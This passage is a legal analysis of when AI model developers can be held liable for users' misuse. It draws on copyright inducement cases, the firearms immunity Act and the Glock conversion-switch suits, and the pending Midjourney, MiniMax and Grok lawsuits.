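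*Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013) concerned isoHunt, a website that helped people find files to download. Its owner, Gary Fung, displayed a list of the 20 highest-grossing films in American cinemas and invited users to upload files for them. He also personally helped users find or play pirated films. A federal appeals court held that the inducement rule covers services as well as devices. The rule can therefore apply to a hosted model.

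The court in *Fung* required only a loose causal link. The studios had to show that people used the service to infringe, but not that Fung's messages had persuaded them to. The judges recognised that this could make liability enormous, so they insisted on proper proof of intent. For a general-purpose model, a court would also need to find that the developer intended to encourage the kind of misuse that occurred. A developer that promoted its model for making sexual images of celebrities should not, on that basis, be liable when someone uses the model to hack a hospital.

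### What would count against a model developer?

Advertising is the easiest evidence to apply to AI. An image company that sells its tool with the words "undress your ex" has invited abuse. A slogan such as "no limits" is more ambiguous. Sony's advertisements urged people to "build a library" of recorded programmes, and the Supreme Court did not treat this as encouragement to infringe because a library could be lawful. Many developers also publish example prompts to show new users what a model can do, and these are usually more specific than slogans. An example prompt that requests a nude picture of a named actress would be hard to interpret as anything but encouragement of misuse.

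A permissive mode is weaker evidence of the developer's purpose, because novelists, doctors and security testers have good reasons to want fewer refusals. Courts would learn more from what the developer called the mode, who it tried to sell the mode to and whether it left the mode on by default. Removing a filter looks worse than never building one. The footnote in *Grokster* protects a company that only fails to act, but removing a filter is an action, and the company probably has a written record of the reason. That reason would be innocent if users had complained that the filter blocked medical drawings, but not if the company had noticed that people cancelled their subscriptions when they could no longer turn photographs of classmates into nudes.

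Training choices can also be evidence of intent. A developer that pays contractors to reward its model for undressing real people has made its purpose fairly clear, and internal messages might show why it did so. A court can infer little about intent from a model having learned about nudity from billions of assorted web pictures. Revenue is weaker evidence against the developer of a general-purpose model than it was against Grokster, because misusers are normally a small share of the customers. Revenue might matter more for a separately priced mode.

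Whether a chatbot's own replies count as encouragement is harder to decide. Grokster and StreamCast answered e-mails from users who wanted help with copyrighted films, and Souter treated those answers as encouragement. A chatbot that explains how to commit fraud gives similar help. But Souter used the e-mails as evidence of what the companies intended, and a reply that nobody at the developer wrote or approved is poor evidence of the developer's intent. It would be better evidence if the developer had trained the model to give it, or had read many such replies and decided to let them continue.

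### The film studios' suits

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing two developers of image and video models, the American company Midjourney and the Chinese company MiniMax. The studios mainly claim that the developers themselves infringed copyright. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) describes the allegation that Midjourney copied the studios' characters during training and then distributed copies to its subscribers. The studios also want to hold the developers liable for infringement by users, and only this claim concerns downstream misuse.

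Inducement and direct infringement require different proof. A direct infringer is liable regardless of intent, and *Cox* limits only liability for other people's infringement. A developer could therefore defeat the inducement claim and still be liable for the same picture if a court decided that the developer, not the user, had made it. The studios have some evidence for this view. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), they allege that MiniMax's outputs often contain costumes and background details that the prompt never specified.

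Nanonoble, a MiniMax affiliate in Singapore, relied on *Cox* in asking the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that it had neither tailored the service to infringement nor encouraged users to infringe (AI Law Wiki, *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026*, 2026). It also argued that 52 of the disputed videos did not count as infringement, because Disney had generated them itself and cannot infringe its own copyright.

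Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case in May 2026, finding that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). MiniMax's advertising made the inducement claim plausible. The company had called its service a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", which would be harmless by itself, but as Loeb & Loeb report, it had also allegedly filled its advertisements with the studios' superheroes and paid Instagram users to promote the service with more of them. This resembles Grokster's newsletter telling users about the popular copyrighted material they could get. The studios still have to prove their allegations.

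The case against Midjourney will be a harder test of inducement. In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to reject the contributory claim because of *Cox*. It argued that it neither displayed copyrighted material nor encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). If that is right, the studios cannot point to the kind of advertising that hurt MiniMax.

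According to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026), the studios reply that their complaints are full of allegations about Midjourney's "intent to facilitate widespread copyright infringement". They also say that Midjourney's motion ignores their vicarious claim, which does not depend on encouragement. Midjourney answers that the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, and that the studios are blaming it for what third parties did, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

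Judge John Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). A magistrate judge has approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the training data, including captions, for its video model and five versions of its image model. The studios need the data for their claim about copying in training. It could also help them prove intent if, for example, it showed that Midjourney had sought out pictures of particular characters and labelled them by name.

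### The Grok suits

Around the start of 2026, users prompted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make pictures of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped down. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) says that Musk played along with the trend and promoted it. Several lawsuits followed. They concern harm to the people in the pictures rather than to copyright owners, so *Grokster* does not govern them, but some of the allegations resemble the evidence in that case.

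In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, according to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). The suits allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). A mode built for nudity is not necessarily a mode for undressing people without their consent, so the states' case would be stronger if they could show that the company promoted it for use on photographs of real people, or kept promoting it after learning that people used it this way. Musk's posts could matter, though a court would have to decide whether a joke about bikini pictures encourages users to make them of strangers.

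A group of women has also brought a proposed class action in California over sexual deepfakes that Grok made of them. The judge let them keep their names secret (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*) and later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). These rulings are procedural and do not decide whether xAI is liable. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI reuses abusive outputs to train Grok (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If true, that would be a wrong by the developer itself, whether or not it encouraged any user.

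xAI has sued a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) contrasts this lawsuit with those that blame the company. But the user and the company can both be responsible. Inducement always involves a user who did something wrong, so proving that the user is guilty does not clear a company that encouraged him.

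### Careless developers and careful lawyers

Inducement is an attractive rule for honest developers because they can comply simply by not encouraging people to break the law. They do not have to guess how effective a jury will expect their filters to be, and they have no reason to refuse lawful requests that resemble misuse. They can also test their models for dangerous capabilities and record the results, since knowledge alone does not make them liable.

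But the inducement rule doesn't cover developers that are indifferent to misuse. Suppose a company releases a voice-cloning tool with no checks, never mentions fraud in its marketing, and ignores complaints from people whose parents have lost their savings to a cloned voice. The company has not promoted fraud, and under the footnote in *Grokster*, failing to prevent misuse is not enough for liability. The families would lose their case even if a simple check would have stopped most of the calls. Many claims against AI developers are about this kind of carelessness, so a rule limited to inducement would leave most of those victims without compensation.

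The rule may also favor companies that keep quiet about their intent. Much of the evidence against StreamCast came from its own employees, including a chief technology officer who said that "the goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued". Lawyers can teach staff not to put such things in writing, so few companies will leave evidence like this again. Two companies with the same product and customers could then get different results because an executive at only one of them had stated its intent.

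Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that inducing patent infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe, but that wilful blindness, though not recklessness, counts as knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

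A developer could meet this test if it suspected that its image tool was popular with abusers and told its staff to stop sampling requests for that reason, but probably not if it deleted its logs because customers want privacy. Wilful blindness replaces only proof of knowledge, and the victims of a careless developer usually lack proof of encouragement. The fryer company had actively sold its product to firms that resold it in the United States, and the dispute was about what it knew. An AI developer may admit that some of its users are criminals but deny that it encouraged any of them.

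### Can a court infer intent from design?

Even if a company never says anything to encourage misuse, courts can arguably infer its intent from what it built. For example, training a model on pairs of clothed and naked photographs of the same people makes it clear that the model is meant to generate nude images from clothed ones, even if the developer never advertises that use.

American tort law often treats a result as intended if the defendant knew that it was substantially certain to happen. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can be substantially certain that somebody will use its model for fraud, so under this test every large developer would "intend" fraud. A court would need a narrower test, such as whether the developer made a design choice that makes little sense unless it wanted the misuse.

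*Grokster* allows some use of a product's design as evidence of intent. Souter read *Sony* as forbidding courts to presume intent "solely" from a product's design or distribution, and he was willing to use the missing filters to support other evidence. *Cox* allows less, because it recognizes only active encouragement or a service tailored to infringement as proof of intent. Design evidence is most useful for showing tailoring, but with a general-purpose model the plaintiff would first have to isolate a component, as the authors suing NVIDIA did.

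Design can also encourage misuse, as when a button labelled "remove clothes" appears whenever someone uploads a photograph of a person. Secretly weakening a filter is different, because users receive no message. Suppose internal e-mails prove that a company did this to keep abusers as paying customers. Souter would probably have found inducement, since he cared about the company's purpose and did not require that a message reach anyone. Under *Cox*, the company could argue that a secret change encourages nobody. That result would be strange, because the company's purpose is just as bad and its product is more dangerous. This is also a reason not to copy the wording of *Cox* into the law of personal injury.

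### Inducement in the three test cases

In the chatbot case, the families would almost certainly lose an inducement claim, because the company never promoted violence. They might compare the chatbot's answers to the e-mails in which Grokster helped its users, but they would need evidence that the company wanted the chatbot to give such answers. If the company had only failed to review the account, the families would have to sue for negligence.

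The image case depends on how the company sold the permissive mode. If it advertised the mode to artists and showed only invented people in its examples, the victims would have little evidence of inducement, even though the company profits from abusive subscribers and could have blocked uploaded photographs. If its examples showed holiday photos turned into nudes, the victims would have a strong claim, and under *Fung* they would not have to prove that their abuser had seen those examples. Internal messages could settle a case between these extremes, so the victims would want to see them before trial.

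In the open-weight case, the developer trained its model to refuse requests for help with hacking, which suggests it did not want people to use the model that way. It may have known that criminals could remove the refusals, but knowing about a possible misuse does not amount to encouraging it. The developer could be liable for inducement if it had published instructions for removing the refusals and recommended the modified model for breaking into other people's computers.

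## Firearms statutes: immunity with exceptions

A legislature can also decide when suppliers must pay for misuse. Congress did so for guns in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which blocks most lawsuits against suppliers over gun crime but lists exceptions. The act is the obvious American precedent for a law protecting AI developers, such as the one the White House has proposed.

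### The lawsuits that led to the Act

In the 1990s, shooting victims and then cities began suing gun manufacturers for marketing and distributing their products carelessly. The manufacturers won most of these cases under existing law.

In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, relatives of shooting victims sued dozens of manufacturers for distributing handguns in ways that fed the illegal market. A federal jury in Brooklyn found some of the companies liable, but in 2001 New York's highest court held that they owed the victims no duty of care. The guns passed through a wholesaler, a shop and often several illegal resales before reaching a criminal, and the companies would have owed the duty to almost anyone a criminal might shoot. The court left open whether a duty could arise on better evidence, such as proof that particular dealers supplied a disproportionate share of crime guns.

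*Merrill v. Navegar*, which California's Supreme Court decided the same year, arose from a 1993 shooting in a San Francisco office tower. The gunman killed eight people, and his weapons included two of Navegar's semi-automatic pistols. The plaintiffs argued that Navegar should never have sold such a gun to the general public, and they pointed to advertising that praised its resistance to fingerprints. A California statute then barred product liability claims based on the argument that a gun's dangers outweigh its benefits. The court held that the plaintiffs could not avoid the statute by calling their claim negligence. The legislature repealed the statute in 2002.

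Congress passed the Act even though the industry was winning most of the lawsuits against it. New York City had sued manufacturers and wholesalers in 2000, accusing them of knowingly supplying the illegal market, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). Other cities had brought similar claims. In the Act's findings, printed in the U.S. Code, Congress worried that "a maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might expand liability in ways no legislature had contemplated.

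### The general bar and the exceptions

The Act bars any "qualified civil liability action" in federal or state court. The U.S. Code defines this as a civil or administrative proceeding against a manufacturer or seller of guns or ammunition, or their trade association, "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of the product. The bar covers damages, fines and court orders, and it applies to both governments and private victims. The Act also required courts to dismiss suits already under way.

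Only federally licensed manufacturers qualify for immunity, and only for guns, ammunition and their component parts. *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA* (Knighton, 2026) reports that a judge ruled in October 2026 that the Act does not protect magazines.

The Act has six exceptions. Four matter more than the other two, which rarely help victims. One of those two allows suits against a supplier convicted of transferring a gun for use in a crime, and the other lets the US Attorney General enforce federal gun laws.

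Victims can sue a seller for negligent entrustment. This means the seller supplied a gun to someone it knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical injury, and the person then used it that way. For example, a dealer might sell a rifle to a customer who has just threatened to shoot his wife. The same exception covers negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness in itself. "Seller" here means an importer, a dealer or an ammunition seller, so the exception doesn't apply to a company that only manufactures guns.

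The most contested exception covers companies that knowingly broke a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. The violation must also have been a proximate cause of the victim's injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. Lawyers call this the predicate exception because the suit depends on an underlying violation. The Act's examples include falsifying sales records and helping someone sell a gun to a person who may not lawfully own one.

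A buyer can also sue for breach of contract or warranty, though this is little use to a stranger whom the buyer shoots.

Finally, an injured person can sue over a defect in design or manufacture if someone was using the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. A hunter could sue if a defect made his rifle go off when he dropped it. But if someone fired the gun through a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense", the Act treats that act as "the sole proximate cause" of the injury. A robbery victim therefore cannot argue that a better lock would have stopped the robber from firing a stolen pistol. For design claims, this rule protects gun manufacturers more than ordinary tort law in California, under which a foreseeable crime does not necessarily end a careless company's responsibility.

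### Mexico's case against the manufacturers

Mexico has one gun store and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but smugglers supply its drug cartels with guns from the United States. In 2021 the Mexican government sued seven American manufacturers, including Smith & Wesson, Colt and Glock. It claimed that as many as 90% of the guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes came from the United States, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

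Mexico's basic complaint was negligence, but the Act bars negligence claims, so Mexico relied on the predicate exception. It alleged that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers. Under federal law, anyone who aids and abets a crime is punishable as if they had committed it, so a manufacturer that aided and abetted an illegal sale would itself have violated a gun-sales law.

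Mexico mainly alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. It also said they failed to control their distribution networks, for example by not banning bulk sales or sales from dealers' homes. And it accused them of designing and marketing guns to appeal to cartels. Colt, for instance, sold a pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata and his slogan, "It is better to die standing than to live on your knees."

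On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting. Justice Elena Kagan explained that the helper must take an active step to further the crime and intend it to succeed. Quoting a 1938 decision, she wrote that he must take part in it "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Courts usually ask whether the defendant helped with a specific crime. A defendant can be liable for helping with a whole category of crimes only if the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Ordinary business that occasionally helps a criminal rarely counts as aiding and abetting. Failing to prevent a crime also rarely counts, unless the defendant had a separate duty to act.

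Kagan illustrated these principles with two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. The pharmacy offered him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because it had both known about the doctor's illegal business and encouraged it.

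In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court reached the opposite result. Victims of an attack by the terrorist group ISIS sued social-media companies because its supporters had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The companies allegedly knew this and did too little to remove the accounts. The Court ordered the suit dismissed because the companies had treated ISIS like their billion-plus other users. They had provided a platform and then, at most, "stood back and watched". They were not liable just because they could have done more to prevent the crimes.

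Mexico's case looked much more like *Taamneh*. Mexico identified no particular illegal sale that a manufacturer had helped with, and it did not name the rogue dealers. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, who sold to dealers, and Mexico gave no convincing reason to think that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. The weak controls it complained about were a failure to act, and the guns that cartels liked were also popular with law-abiding customers. Kagan also doubted whether even supplying a known rogue dealer on ordinary terms could ever be aiding and abetting by itself.

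Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but emphasised a different reason. She read the Act as leaving legislatures, rather than courts, to decide which duties the gun industry owes. In her view, Mexico's suit failed because it complained about practices that no legislature had banned. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the predicate exception might require an earlier finding of guilt or liability. That would make the exception far harder to use, since plaintiffs would have to wait for someone else to win a case first.

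The Court's account of aiding and abetting matters beyond guns, although state courts can apply their own versions of the doctrine. An AI developer that knows only that some of its millions of users commit fraud is in much the same position as Twitter. The developer of a hosted model can be closer to the pharmacy's position, because it may know that a particular account is running a scam. Even then, serving the account on the usual terms would probably not be enough for liability. A victim would have a much better case if a salesperson had learned about the scam and offered the customer a discount and a higher usage limit.

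A chatbot gives a criminal tailored help, whereas Twitter only hosted what ISIS supporters wrote. Victims could cite this difference as evidence of how much help the criminal received, but aiding and abetting also requires an intention to help. An automatic answer does little to prove intent, either here or in an inducement claim.

### How the states reopened liability

Because the predicate exception depends on statutes, states can extend its reach by passing new ones or applying old ones in new ways. In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. In *Soto v. Bushmaster*, families of the victims argued that selling such a rifle to civilians was negligent entrustment. Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected that theory in 2019 but voted four to three to let them pursue a claim that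 the company had violated the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act by promoting criminal use of the rifle in its advertising.

That statute covers trade in general and does not mention guns, but the majority thought it was "applicable" to gun marketing because a court could apply it that way. Insurers for Remington, the bankrupt company behind the Bushmaster brand, settled with the families for $73 million in 2022. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the killer, which would have been hard to prove.

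The federal appeals court for New York had taken a narrower view in 2008, when it ruled against New York City in the suit that began before the Act. The court held that the general criminal nuisance law the city relied on did not qualify as a predicate statute. To qualify, a statute had to expressly regulate guns, have been applied by courts to gun sales, or clearly involve the purchase and sale of guns.

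New York's legislature responded in 2021 with a nuisance law aimed at the gun industry. It prohibits companies from knowingly or recklessly contributing to a danger to public safety through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. It also requires them to "establish and utilize reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent unlawful possession, use and sale of their products. These include screening out people who buy guns on behalf of others. Governor Andrew Cuomo said the law would "right the wrong" that Congress had done.

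A trade association and 14 companies challenged the law before New York had enforced it against any of them. In July 2025 the Second Circuit upheld it, reasoning that a statute about guns is plainly "applicable" to selling them. The challengers argued that the exception covers only specific obligations like those in the Act's examples, but the court noted that the Act introduces those examples with the word "including," so they do not limit the exception. Because the challengers had contested the whole law in advance, they also had to show that it could never validly apply.

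Judge Dennis Jacobs reluctantly agreed with the result. He called New York's law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run" the federal Act and warned that vague duties could expose the industry to ruinous litigation. He also noted that New York's law covers recklessness, whereas the federal exception requires a knowing violation. A plaintiff suing over a shooting may therefore have to prove more than New York's law demands. It is unclear what a company must know to violate a reasonableness standard knowingly, because it will usually know what controls it has but may sincerely believe they are reasonable.

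Barr, Philbin and colleagues (2026) urged the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a narrow exception into a broad loophole. The Court declined on 15 June 2026, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way*. The denial leaves the law in force but does not mean the justices approve of it. New York has used the law against companies that sold parts for untraceable home-made guns.

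California's Firearm Industry Responsibility Act, passed in 2022, does more to help plaintiffs. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127 (Gabriel)* (2025), a court must presume a company lacked reasonable controls if its conduct created a foreseeable risk of the harm and reasonable controls could have prevented or substantially reduced it. The company must then prove that it had such controls. It must also take reasonable precautions against supplying dealers that lack reasonable controls, which is close to the duty Mexico wanted the Supreme Court to recognise. The state, cities, counties and injured people can all sue. A federal judge has temporarily blocked a separate part of the law, on "abnormally dangerous" products, but left the rules on reasonable controls in force while the challenge continues.

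### Pistols that convert to machine guns

States have used these laws to challenge a product's design. A "switch" is a small device that turns a semi-automatic Glock pistol, which fires once per trigger pull, into a machine gun. New Jersey alleges, in a complaint summarised in the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Platkin v. Glock, Inc* (2025), that a switch costs less than $20, takes minutes to install and lets the pistol fire up to 1,200 rounds a minute. The complaint describes a 2023 shooting in Newark in which someone fired 28 rounds in just over a second.

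The switches that convert Glock pistols to automatic fire are illegal, and Glock does not install them. The states allege that Glock knows its pistols are unusually easy to convert and has refused to redesign them. Chicago brought the first suit in March 2024 under a new Illinois law (City of Chicago, 2024). Minnesota and New Jersey followed, and Delaware sued in October 2026 (Seagraves, 2026).

Glock argues that the harm comes from criminals who alter its pistols after sale, and that the Act was meant to exclude such claims. Judges have so far let the cases continue. In August 2025 a Minnesota judge found that the state had adequately alleged that conversion was "foreseeable and known" to Glock, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against Glock* (2025). A month later a Cook County judge allowed Chicago's case under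 an exception to the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Glock Inc. Must Face Chicago Lawsuit Over Pistol ‘Switches’* (2025). The Cook County judge later refused to let Glock appeal immediately, but the Illinois Supreme Court has ordered a lower court to hear an early appeal by Smith & Wesson in a different case, according to Beecher Local's *Glock can’t appeal judge’s greenlighting of Chicago’s ‘switches’ suit* (2026).

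In the New Jersey ruling, from October 2025, Judge Lisa Adubato gave the fullest explanation of how such a case can survive *Smith & Wesson*. She contrasted Mexico's general accusations with New Jersey's detailed claim that Glock had deliberately designed its pistols to be easy to convert and kept selling them despite repeated warnings. She thought that if the state proved this, Glock's conduct would approach the culpable participation that Kagan required.

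The ruling is generous to the state. Kagan held that making a lawful gun that criminals also like is not helping them commit crimes, and most Glock owners have never wanted a switch, though they may value the simple trigger mechanism that happens to accept one. The judge also accepted that a breach of New Jersey's product liability statute could count as a predicate violation. If higher courts agree, plaintiffs can bring design claims through the predicate exception and avoid the clause that makes a deliberate crime the sole proximate cause.

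Some states have also banned sales directly. Since 1 July 2026, licensed dealers in California may not sell a "machinegun-convertible pistol", according to Contra Costa News' *Governor Newsom Signs Law Banning Glock Pistols in California* (2025). The ban covers pistols that have a cruciform trigger bar and can be converted into machine guns by hand or with common household tools. People who already own one may keep it, according to Fox LA's *California bans Glock-style handguns from commercial sale*.

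A ban like this specifies what the manufacturer must change, which "reasonable controls" does not. It can still be unclear which products the ban covers. Glock has sued Connecticut over a similar law, and Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban* reports its complaint that officials would not say whether certain pistols were illegal. Glock has also sued Maryland, according to *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban* (Knighton, 2026).

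The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would undo much of what the states have done. It would extend the bar to harm from the alteration or modification of a gun, and to accessories such as magazines. A predicate claim would have to be based on a statute that imposes "specific and concrete obligations" on the industry, and could not rest on negligence or nuisance. The draft would also expressly override state laws that create liability for criminal misuse.

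### Did immunity cost lives?

There is little evidence on this. Congress applied the Act to every state at once, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it. Gun deaths also depend on policing, poverty, drug markets and many other things. The same legislation also required licensed dealers to supply a lock or secure storage device with most handguns, so a fall in accidental shootings could reflect the locks even if immunity had made manufacturers less careful.

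The evidence on safety features is mostly anecdotal. In 2000, while cities were suing it, Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government to add locks to its guns and develop models that only their owners could fire. Gun owners boycotted the company and the agreement soon collapsed. The episode suggests that lawsuits can push a manufacturer towards safer designs, but that opposition from customers can reverse the change.

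The Glock allegations fit the theory that immunity weakens the incentive to improve a design. New Jersey says Glock ignored requests from law enforcement for years, even though it had shown in Europe that it could make pistols that resist conversion. But no court has tested these claims, and Glock might have ignored the requests even without the Act, since plaintiffs rarely won before 2005 either. This evidence is not enough to estimate how many deaths immunity caused or prevented.

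### The Act rewritten for a model developer

Congress could copy the Act for AI with few changes of wording. The table shows what each clause would become.

| Clause of the firearms Act | Version for a model developer | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| General bar | Nobody may sue a developer over harm from someone else's unlawful use of its model. | Gun manufacturers need a federal licence to qualify, and model developers have no equivalent. |
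| Convicted supplier | A victim may sue a developer convicted of supplying a model for use in a crime. | Such convictions would be very rare. |
| Negligent entrustment | A victim may sue a developer that serves someone it knows, or should know, is likely to use the model to injure people. | The clause covers only risks of physical injury, so it omits fraud and sexual images. |
| Knowing violation | A victim may sue if the developer knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing models and this caused the harm. | Few such laws exist. |
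| Contract and warranty | A customer may sue over a broken promise about the model. | Most victims are not customers. |
| Design defect | An injured person may sue over a defective model, but a user's deliberate crime is the sole proximate cause of any harm it does. | Victims of crime could not sue over weak safeguards. |
| Government enforcement | The US Attorney General may enforce federal AI laws. | Congress would first have to pass them. |

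The design clause would protect developers the most. In the firearms Act, it applies when a criminal act causes the "discharge" of a gun, so Congress would have to choose an AI equivalent. If it chose "any output that a user requests in order to commit a crime", a developer could remove every refusal from its model and still defeat a design claim. Congress could limit this protection by dropping the words "sole proximate cause" and leaving courts to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the crime.

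The strength of the knowing-violation clause depends on the statutes a company can violate. Federal and state law already required gun dealers to check buyers' backgrounds, keep records and refuse certain customers. Kagan noted that the industry was "already highly regulated" when she declined to treat a failure to do more as aiding and abetting. AI law imposes far fewer duties. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but a missing report will seldom be the proximate cause of a fraud or a shooting.

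Jackson's defence of the Act is therefore weaker for AI. Leaving an industry's duties to legislatures makes sense if legislatures have set some. If Congress granted immunity first and promised to set duties later, neither legislatures nor courts would have decided how careful a developer must be.

States might fill the gap, as they did for guns. If an AI statute had the same predicate exception, New York could require "reasonable controls" against misuse of models, and California could presume that a developer lacked them. Much of the protection would then depend on state law, and standards would vary by state. Congress could prevent this with wording like the Senate draft's, but victims would then have few claims left.

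### Guns and models

A gun manufacturer, like Sony with its video recorders, loses control of its product once it sells it, but the developer of a hosted model can still suspend an account or change the model for everyone without a recall. Mexico's lawsuit failed partly because the manufacturers were two levels away from the dealers who broke the law, whereas a company that runs its own chatbot serves its users directly.

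A pistol also works the same way for a robber as for a homeowner, so a law that bans a design to stop criminals takes it from every buyer. An AI model can sometimes distinguish lawful from unlawful uses, because users often reveal what they want in their requests. Safeguards can therefore stop some misuse without taking the product away from everyone else, though they will also block some lawful requests.

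Congress also wanted the Act to preserve citizens' access to guns for lawful purposes such as hunting and self-defence, which it linked to constitutional rights. This reason does not carry over easily to AI, because the Second Amendment does not protect access to chatbots. Access to AI may still be valuable enough to justify some protection for developers, but that depends on weighing its benefits against its harms, including the injuries that better safeguards would have prevented.

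The comparison works best for open-weight models. The developer has no more control over a downloaded copy than Glock has over a pistol it sold ten years ago. Removing a model's refusals is also a lot like installing a switch, since in both cases a criminal uses a cheap alteration to defeat a limit the maker built in. But New Jersey's case against Glock relies on there being a better design, and an open-weight developer could answer that it knows of no way to make refusals permanent while still letting lawful users alter the model.

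### Immunity in the three test cases

In the chatbot case, the general bar would block an ordinary negligence claim because the deaths resulted from a user's crime. The families' best option would be negligent entrustment, a theory that plaintiffs are already trying against AI companies. The company built the chatbot and supplied it to the killer, so it could not argue that it was only a manufacturer. The families would still have to show that the company should have known from the flag and his later questions that he was likely to hurt someone. An aiding-and-abetting claim would fail because nobody at the company wanted the attack. The design clause would defeat any argument that the chatbot should have refused to answer.

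The people in the image case would do worse. Their injuries are not physical, so negligent entrustment would not help them even if they had reported the abusers by name. They would need to show that the company had knowingly violated a statute. A law like Tennessee's ELVIS Act would help only if abuse were the permissive mode's primary purpose, but many subscribers use it for lawful art. A state could change the result by requiring image companies to take reasonable steps to block uploaded photographs of people who have not consented. The victims could then sue if the company knew about the requirement and ignored it.

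In the open-weight case, the hospital and the patient would almost certainly lose under the Act as rewritten. The developer did not know the criminals, made no promise to the hospital and broke no law on releasing models. The plaintiffs might argue, as New Jersey does against Glock, that the developer's decision to publish an easily altered model caused the harm. That argument could succeed only if a statute restricted the release of such models and a court found that the developer had knowingly violated it.

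## Whether a model's output is a product, speech or third-party content

Congress has not given AI developers the immunity it gave gun manufacturers, so developers look for protection in existing law. Three defences can end a case before a court considers whether the developer was careless. The developer can argue that its model's output is not a product, that the First Amendment protects the output as speech, or that the output is third-party content. Section 230, a federal statute, often prevents victims from suing over third-party content.

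Developers usually raise these defences in a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law offers a remedy. A plaintiff who loses at this stage may never see the company's internal records. The defence that output is not a product protects developers least, because a victim whose product liability claim fails can still sue for negligence, while the other two defences could defeat both claims.

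### Ideas and products

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants, and they sued the book's American publisher. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. The judges feared that strict liability for errors would discourage people from sharing ideas. The plaintiffs suggested limiting liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but the court saw no clear line between those and other ideas that lead people to act.

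But the Ninth Circuit accepted that some information is a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the Ninth Circuit compared such a chart to a compass. It added in passing that software might be similar if it failed to do what it was designed to do. In the same conversation, a general-purpose model can write working computer code, which looks more like the compass, and explain the history of poisons, which looks more like the encyclopedia.

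The court also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia, and its authors were not defendants. A developer has much more influence over its model's answers than Putnam had over the encyclopedia's contents.

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company. Misuse cases raise the same threshold questions, although *Garcia* was not one.

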